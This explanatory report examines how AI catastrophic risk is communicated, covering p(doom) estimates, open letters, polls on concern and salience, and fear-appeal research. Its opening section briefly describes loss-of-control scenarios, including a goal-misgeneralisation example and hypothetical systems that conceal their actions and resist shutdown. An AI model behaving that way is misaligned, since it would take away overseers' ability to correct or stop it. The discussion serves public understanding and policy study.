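# Communicating AI catastrophic risk to the public and to foreign governments

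## What is being communicated, to whom, and what counts as success?

Since 2023 a growing number of scientists, AI company employees, campaigners and politicians have warned that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. They address both the public, whose votes and letters might push governments to act, and governments themselves. They include foreign governments because several countries, above all the United States and China, are developing advanced AI, and much of the danger would remain if only one of them took the warning seriously.

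Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions. Existential risk covers only the chance that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

### The warning

The core message is that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system would do what its makers intend. If it goes wrong, or if someone misuses it, a great many people could die. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a news explainer for readers new to the subject, describes two broad paths to catastrophe: misuse by people and loss of control.

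Misuse is the easier risk to picture. AI gives someone who wants to do harm the skill they lack, for instance by helping them design a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

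Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or shut down advanced AI systems. It can happen without anyone intending harm. The usual explanation of how it might come about starts with a system that has learned the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a small example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that nobody meant to teach it, and its good performance in training had hidden this.

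A missed coin harms nobody, but a system with the same kind of flaw could be dangerous if it could also plan over long periods, conceal what it is doing and resist shutdown. It would cause disaster only if it had the capabilities to undermine human control and tended to use them that way, and if people had deployed it somewhere with enough access to do damage. Experts disagree about whether this will ever happen. Some think AI will never acquire the capabilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time; others consider extinction a plausible outcome. The Report, whose evidence stops in December 2025, judged that the AI systems of that time could not cause a loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated that judgement in August 2026 but cites the Report for it, so the two are not independent assessments.

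Sceptics tend to focus on the most dramatic scenario, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design until the process is beyond its makers' control. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) objects that present systems improve only against objectives that people supply, and asks what objective could have led a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. That is a fair question for anyone who forecasts runaway self-improvement, but neither misuse nor the three conditions for loss of control require a self-improving machine.

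### What "a 10% chance" means

Researchers often express the risk as p(doom), their estimate of the probability of doom. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has put it at 10% to 20%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios points out that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation, so they are not all estimating the same thing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as giving a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

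Surveys of researchers have a similar problem. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 replies. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, so an advocate can accurately quote 16% and a sceptic 5% from the same data. Some researchers reject the exercise altogether. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined to take part because the questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat.

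This number expresses how confident the speaker feels, not a rate calculated from past extinctions, and Hinton himself calls such estimates a wild guess. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to explain what gets lost. Suppose you have seen three of the die's six faces, and one has a star while two are blank. Going by those three faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But you know of only one star among six faces, so your evidence supports a star only to the degree of 1/6. Any of the hidden faces might also have a star, so a star remains plausible to the degree of 4/6. The roll is random, but you are also ignorant of what the hidden faces show, and you can't work that out by reasoning about randomness.

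Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in the case of AI, and that a single percentage conceals how much of it there is. He proposes splitting an expert's view into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). An expert who sets the ignorance aside would state a probability of *C* / (*C* + *N*). For the die, that gives (1/6) / (3/6), or one third. An expert with *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.75 and *I* = 0 would say 25%. An expert with *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003 and *I* = 0.996 would also say 25%, but his answer gives the audience almost no information because he is almost entirely ignorant of the outcome.

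Lay listeners cannot tell these two experts apart, and they make their own comparisons. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* uses the analogy of Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but to people outside it sounds like a failed safety inspection.

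People often misunderstand even familiar probabilities. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what such a forecast means. New York was the only city where a majority chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on three in ten days like this one. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan preferred "30% of the time", followed by "in 30% of the area". Forecasters can clear up the confusion by saying which class of days they mean, but a probability of human extinction has no comparable class of events to refer to.

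Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* concludes from this that p(doom) is the wrong tool, because no observation short of the catastrophe could correct it. *How do we make uncertainty usable* defends such numbers with the example of investors, who put a price on the chance that a particular company will go bankrupt even though it cannot go bankrupt often enough to yield a frequency. The example only partly supports using such numbers for AI, because investors can study thousands of other bankruptcies and lose money when they misjudge. The passenger in the Boeing comparison may be wrong about the kind of evidence behind the 10%, but she is right to think that builders who cannot rule out disaster owe her a reason for going ahead, and their ignorance is a weak one.

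### The public warnings of 2023 to 2025

The current run of public warnings began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. It collected 31,810 signatures.

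Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the preamble gave the purpose as making it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement didn't ask anyone to stop doing anything, which probably explains much about who signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, professors at Chinese universities, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta signed.

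In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian organisation that has worked on AI risk for two decades. They attach no percentage to the claim and say they are not exaggerating for effect. They add that the situation is not hopeless, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. The book became a New York Times best-seller, and reviewers were divided over it.

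On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further than its earlier call for a six-month pause. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, counted more than 1,000 signatories at the launch, including a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. How strict a ban this would be is open to interpretation. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed it and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The institute's web pages have shown totals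 of 71,390 and 134,015 signatures, presumably from different dates.

The people behind these texts have different standing with an audience. Scientists such as Hinton and Bengio offer expertise, though equally eminent colleagues contradict them. Company staff know the systems at first hand, but their employers are building what they warn about, a paradox that Klainerman and others have noted. It applies to the executives who signed the 2023 statement and, less directly, to the employees who issued a statement in July 2026 and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who publicly resigned that September. Campaign groups organise the letters and then reuse them. PauseAI's *Don't Let AI Companies Gamble With Our Future*, for example, opens its appeal to the public with the 2023 statement and the 2025 call for a prohibition. Politicians joined later, from both ends of the political spectrum. Senator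 Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Steve Bannon, a strategist allied with President Trump, signed the call for a prohibition.

### Four outcomes, and a fifth for foreign governments

Signatures are easy to count, but they do not show whether a warning has worked on anyone who had not already accepted it. Suppose a voter thinks AI might well kill everyone and favours a ban on superintelligence when a pollster mentions one, but names the cost of housing when asked what matters most to her and has never written to her representative about AI. The campaign has succeeded with her on belief in the danger and support for a policy, but not on salience (how high she ranks the issue among the problems she cares about) or action.

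Advocates often treat these as one thing, public concern. Belief and salience are the easiest to confuse, because survey questions encourage it. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The poll doesn't quite measure salience, because respondents did not have to rank AI against other issues and could have called any number of them global priorities too.

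For foreign governments, a fifth outcome is a change in official position or conduct. A government might state a new position in a speech or signed declaration, or change its conduct by, for instance, requiring safety tests before a company releases a model. Because a government can change its stated position without changing its conduct, a new phrase in a communiqué is weaker evidence of success than a new rule.

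### How researchers measure the effect of a message

In an opinion poll, pollsters ask the same questions of a sample of people chosen to resemble the population. For example, asking 1,000 adults "Should companies be allowed to build superintelligence?" gives an estimate of policy support. Polls can also measure belief, and they can measure salience if people are asked to rank issues or to name the most important one unprompted. They measure action only through what people say they have done or would do. A single poll can't show what caused an opinion, and its results are easy to overstate. The poll that accompanied the October 2025 statement found that 5% of US adults supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, restated this as a claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, as Nolan reports. But someone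 who does not support unregulated development may want a regulated race, or have no view.

Researchers use survey experiments to test whether a message changes anything. Suppose a computer randomly assigns half of 2,000 participants to read a paragraph about loss of control and the other half to read about gardening, and then everyone answers the same questions. If 46% of the first group and 40% of the second support a ban, the paragraph's estimated effect is six percentage points, because chance alone decided who read what. The method can measure changes in belief, salience and policy support, and also in action if the researchers offer a link for writing to a representative and count who uses it. Unless they survey participants again weeks later, they learn only about the effect in the first few minutes.

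Random assignment separates this from a simple before-and-after comparison, such as Kestin and Soares's survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The survey had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and some may have felt pressure to give the answer Soares had just argued for. The rise may well be real, but the design cannot measure how much of it the arguments produced.

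MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, compares many messages at once. Respondents see a series of small sets, perhaps four messages at a time from a list of twelve, and pick the most and least compelling in each. If a message appears 200 times, and respondents pick it as most compelling 90 times and least compelling 30 times, a simple score is (90 − 30) / 200, or +0.30. Another message that also appears 200 times, with 40 best and 80 worst picks, scores −0.20. These scores give a clear ranking, but only relative to the other messages on the list, so the winner on a weak list may persuade nobody. Respondents are also not always good judges of what would change their own minds. MaxDiff therefore measures none of the four outcomes directly, and campaigners mostly use it to choose which messages to test in a proper experiment.

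A dial test gives even finer detail. Perhaps thirty people listen to a two-minute script, each turning a dial between 0 and 100 as their reaction changes, and researchers plot the average for each second. If the line rises while the narrator describes a cyberattack and falls when she gives a percentage, the scriptwriter knows which sentence to cut. The dial measures momentary approval or dislike in a small group. It does not show whether they believe the script, let alone whether any of them will make a phone call because of it.

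## How worried is the public, and how much does it care?

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, and nearly three in four say they are concerned that it might threaten human survival. Yet only 6% of voters in a 2026 poll named AI as one of their two most important issues.

### What the September 2026 polls found

Four pollsters asked Americans about the danger from AI in September 2026. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned in protest, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, so respondents had probably heard more about it than they would have a few months earlier.

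In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned, 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. Misuse worried more people than loss of control did. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

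Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September and asked how great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Of those surveyed, 17% thought it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63% (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Only 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). In a CBS News poll published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to the headline of the CBS News report (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

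The fourth poll came from AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the survey organisation NORC. It interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% described the pace of AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow".

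Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, and Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers. Many online polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes such polls from its review of five American surveys. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. Careless respondents inflate rare, extreme answers the most. The finding that 17% think destruction almost certain is therefore more doubtful than the finding that a majority see at least a moderate risk.

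The September news doesn't seem to explain these results, because the figures that can be compared with earlier polls hardly moved. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% already held that view in February 2026. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The large shift came between 2022 and 2023, when the share who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% to 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). It was again 52% in June 2026. The pause letter and the extinction statement both date from 2023, but chatbots also came into mass use that year, so the trend alone can't show how much each contributed.

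### How the wording moves the answer

Pollsters can change how many people appear enthusiastic about AI by offering a middle answer. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% do, while 9% say they are more excited. Quinnipiac asks only whether AI will do more good or more harm, and 34% say more good. A lobbyist could therefore quote either 9% or 34% as the share of Americans who like AI. Roser's conclusion still holds, because negative views outnumber positive ones in all five surveys he compares.

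Results vary even more between polls when the question is about extinction. Since 2023 YouGov, which surveys an opt-in online panel, has asked a question close to Quinnipiac's, about how concerned people are, "if at all", about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of the 20,810 adults asked in 2023, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% together. By 2026 the figure was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives, according to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both are well below the 73% that Quinnipiac found for the whole country.

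Several differences between the two polls could each explain part of the gap. Quinnipiac asks whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, and someone who sees only a small chance of disaster can agree with that. YouGov asks about AI actually ending the human race, and its "if at all" signals that having no concern is an acceptable answer. Quinnipiac's respondents also speak to an interviewer, while YouGov's answer on a screen. To measure the effect of the wording, someone would have to assign the two versions at random within a single survey.

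The two questions also share a weakness, because how "concerned" someone is depends on both how likely they think an outcome is and how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at one in a thousand might truthfully say they are very concerned. So neither poll measures the share of people who expect a catastrophe.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The poll ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026 and was reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

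| What the question asks about | Pollster and date | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | YouGov, 2023 | 46% |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |

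Poll answers can be inconsistent even when the question asks what is likely. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, most respondents thought AI would destroy humanity one day, but 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). At least a tenth of the sample must have held both views. The two are compatible, since people could misuse a less intelligent AI to destroy humanity, but more probably these respondents had never considered the two ideas together.

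Another YouGov result suggests that people are reacting to a mental image rather than estimating the risk. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned. Anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will, so at least as many people should have been concerned as when the question named AI. Fewer were than in either 2023 or 2026, when YouGov asked about AI, even among conservatives. Some of the difference may come from polling at different times, but naming AI probably brings the danger to mind in a way that "a technology" does not.

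### Slow down, pause or stop

Support for halting AI development depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Public First asked people to choose between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing, for the benefits. With no option to slow down, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a halt, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many respondents must have supported both.

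So a campaigner can report 30%, 48% or about 65% support for roughly the same policy. The 30% figure is the best guide to how many people would choose a halt over the alternatives, while the 65% figure is a better guide to how many would tolerate one, which would also matter to a government that imposed a pause. Most people who pick "slow down" from a list would probably not protest if the government went further, though none of these polls included that question.

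The share saying "too fast" depends less on which answers a poll offers. In February, Pew offered a "not sure" answer, and 16% chose it. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no one undecided, yet nearly the same share said "too fast" in both polls. Those who chose "not sure" seem to be mainly people who would otherwise have said that the pace is about right or too slow.

Safety rules attract the widest agreement. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. Pollsters add such clauses to make people consider a downside, but this one hardly does so because a majority of the public wants slower development anyway.

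### Differences between parties and countries

Worry about AI is common among both liberals and conservatives in the United States, but it is now more common among liberals. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending the human race. Since then, concern has risen by 19 points among liberals, while concern among conservatives has not changed.

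Opinions about the pace of development hint at the same partisan split. In a poll of 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about half of Republicans. The two pollsters use different methods, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap in a poll of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. President Trump has dismissed the warnings, and some Republicans may be following his lead. The most alarmed are an exception, as Landymore reports that the 17% who think destruction is almost certain are split evenly between Trump and Harris voters.

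People outside the United States are generally more positive about AI. Gallup found that more people feel positive than negative about it in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The pessimism is concentrated in rich countries where many people use AI every day, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Ipsos also found that Americans lean negative, with 35% rating AI's present effect on society as negative, 10% as positive, and most as mixed (*Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*).

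These questions all concern AI in general, and people who are enthusiastic about AI can still support rules for it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulating AI varied in strength, but the average was clearly positive in every country, and China's was among the highest.

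Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment to find out what kind of AI rules people want. Each respondent saw pairs of invented proposals and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered on its own by comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it.

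Respondents chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first ones about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also favored international rules over national ones, but by only about 3 points. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

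That is awkward for anyone who wants Washington and Beijing to agree on limits, but it falls well short of public hostility. When people rated the proposals one at a time, even the less popular kinds scored above the midpoint across the whole sample. The proposals also covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and international rules did best in warfare, where one country's choices most obviously endanger others. Support for international rules on superintelligence might be higher, since it would endanger other countries in the same way, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about it.

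### Why worried people rank AI low

In a June 2025 study, the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with public awareness of AI, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries and found that AI ranked below other problems. A year later The Argument found the same pattern among American voters. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, although 27% thought it likely to cause extinction.

Believing that AI will probably cause human extinction seems to have almost no bearing on whether voters treat it as a political priority. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of the voters who expect extinction therefore ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. That gap may be due to rounding.

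AI ranks low partly because the question lets voters choose only two issues, and more immediate concerns, such as paying rent, compete for those places. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. He notes that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. This fits his explanation, but it concerns jobs, and people can't experience extinction the way they can experience job losses.

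AI is not unusual in this respect. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Yet American candidates hardly ever campaign on preventing nuclear war.

Many people have also given the subject little thought before a pollster raises it. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that AI is not "very front of mind" for the general public. On some questions, about a fifth of Pew's respondents say they are not sure. Some of the others may be giving an opinion they formed on the spot and will soon forget.

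Even voters who have thought hard about AI may not see what to do about it. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at it. It is hard to vote on an issue when neither party seems to offer anything. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on people, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". One driver can't show what the country thinks, but resignation like his would explain how someone can take the danger seriously and still not name it as a priority.

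In a different AP-NORC result, about eight in ten adults say it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). This is limited evidence of high salience, because about as many say the same about protecting workers, and most say it about the environment and the economy. About half say it about innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

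The Argument's poll is from before the September warnings, and none of the September results above ranks AI against other issues, so AI's rank may have risen since. Jain expects any change to be sudden. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they did not show beforehand how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. Ortutay and Sanders report that by October 2026 data centres, a part of the subject that voters can see for themselves, were already playing a prominent role in major races.

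## Do arguments about catastrophe change people's minds?

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe change people's minds, but only slightly. People who have just read or heard one typically raise their estimate of the danger by a few percentage points. Researchers have hardly studied whether the change lasts. The arguments seem to have much less effect on how much priority people give the danger, which campaigners were already struggling to raise.

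### Reasons to expect resistance

Some campaigners expect talk of extinction to put people off altogether. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give psychological reasons to expect this, although they take existential risk seriously.

Arguments about catastrophe can fail to change people's minds partly because people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the reminder or by holding on more tightly to their self-esteem and existing beliefs. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone might look for a flaw in the argument to stop thinking about it. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore expect most people to dismiss a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, once it has caught their attention.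 They suspect that people who work on AI safety misjudge how the public will react because they are themselves unusually able to face such messages.

People also underestimate exponential growth. In the old story of the chessboard, a ruler agrees to pay one grain of rice for the first square and twice as much for each square after that. The payment is about two billion grains for the 32nd square and about nine quintillion for the 64th. Even highly educated people who know about this bias make the mistake. Someone who makes it will find a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up their own development, far-fetched. This is a problem only for warnings that depend on runaway self-improvement, not for warnings about misuse.

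Finally, people remember information better when they can connect it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people know the idea only from films like *The Matrix*. But *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, helped to mobilise the public even though few people had lived through one. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that audiences in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many millions of people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Hardly any of the film's American viewers had been in a bombed city, though. Pictures and a good film seem to have been enough for them, so personal experience can't be strictly necessary.

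Trippenbach and colleagues take all these ideas from research on other subjects. Their own evidence about AI includes a MaxDiff ranking in which existential risk came last, and search data showing that very few people look up "AI extinction". They also cite polls in which about 60% of people are concerned about loss of control. A person can accept that a danger is real without ever searching for it online, so the data are better evidence of whether warnings of extinction mobilise people than of whether they persuade them.

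### What frightening messages do

Health campaigners have argued for more than half a century about whether fear appeals, messages that describe a danger in order to make people act, are effective. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, but the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, an influential account of when frightening messages work. Someone who receives such a message first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If she finds it serious, she then judges whether she can do anything about it. This judgement combines response efficacy, her belief that the recommended action would work, and self-efficacy, her belief that she can carry it out.

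A person who believes that a threat is serious and that she can do something about it deals with the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. If she is frightened but sees no way out, she deals with her fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* uses the usual names for these responses, danger control and fear control. On this model, the resistance that Trippenbach and colleagues describe occurs when a warning leaves people feeling helpless.

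Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled experiments on 248 separate samples with 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (*d* = 0.29). If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who received a frightening message ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

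Messages that assured people they could act, or that acting would help, had a larger effect (0.43) than messages without such assurance (0.21). This supports a weaker version of Witte's model. In the stronger version, fear without a remedy backfires, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals did so. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, so a campaigner who has already made the danger sound serious probably gains nothing by making it sound worse.

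Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested terror management theory, since 89 of the studies used messages that explicitly mentioned death. They concluded that the theory's predictions failed, but their figures give it some support. When researchers measured the effect on the same day, it averaged 0.16 for messages that mentioned death and 0.34 for those that did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat two results as different only if their confidence intervals, the ranges of plausible values around each estimate, do not overlap. These two overlap only slightly, and intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so mentioning death may well weaken a message at first. Messages that mentioned death still had a positive effect on the same day, and their effect averaged 0.35 in studies that waited more than two weeks to measure it.

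Their results also give some support to the worry about personal reference points. Messages that stressed how likely the danger was to affect the listener changed behaviour, while those that stressed only its severity changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Warnings about AI tend to put heavy stress on severity. "Everyone dies" includes the listener, but she learns little from it about how the danger would reach her.

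Other researchers think fear appeals change behaviour only under narrow conditions. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) covers only the six experiments it found that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. Raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). Most of the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled measured attitudes or intentions, which are easier to shift than behaviour, and this may explain much of the disagreement. In *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, fear appeals also affected attitudes more than intentions, and the only study that measured behaviour found that fear made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

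Most of this research is about health, where the remedy usually protects the person who adopts it, as when a smoker quits. Writing to a representative about AI doesn't make a citizen any safer unless many other people, and eventually a government, act too. The Minnesota truck driver who said he couldn't do anything to control AI was expressing a common view. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans how much various actors could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. On a scale from 1 to 7, governments scored 5.78 and typical individual citizens 3.04, the lowest of the six kinds of actor.

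Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined two kinds of reassurance across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Telling people that the recommended action works made fear appeals more effective, but telling them that they are capable of doing it made no measurable difference. An AI campaign that explains how quick it is to write to a politician may therefore be addressing a doubt that few people have. Evidence that such letters have changed a law would probably help more.

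### How bad people think extinction would be

Many people who work on existential risk think extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe with survivors, because it would also destroy humanity's whole future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) presented the public with a version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. The question is which step is worse: from no catastrophe to 80% dead, or from 80% dead to everyone dead. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, but only the second removes any chance of recovery.

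Of the British participants who ranked the outcomes as expected, 23% thought the step to extinction was the worse one, compared with 24 out of 28 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause. Advocates who assume that the word "extinction" carries special weight are therefore judging the public by their own unusual standard.

Schubert and colleagues randomly gave other participants altered versions of the scenario to find out why. They repeated the experiment in the United States.

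| Version of the scenario | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a utopia | 77% | 67% |

People seem to concentrate on the deaths. When the victims are zebras, or when humans die out through sterility and nobody is killed, more participants notice that something else would be lost, although chance could explain the sterility result in the American sample. The reminder produced the most useful result for anyone writing about AI, because it is short enough for a leaflet and roughly doubled the share of participants who saw extinction as uniquely bad. Many people have evidently never had reason to make this judgement, and they will reconsider it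 when someone points out what they have missed.

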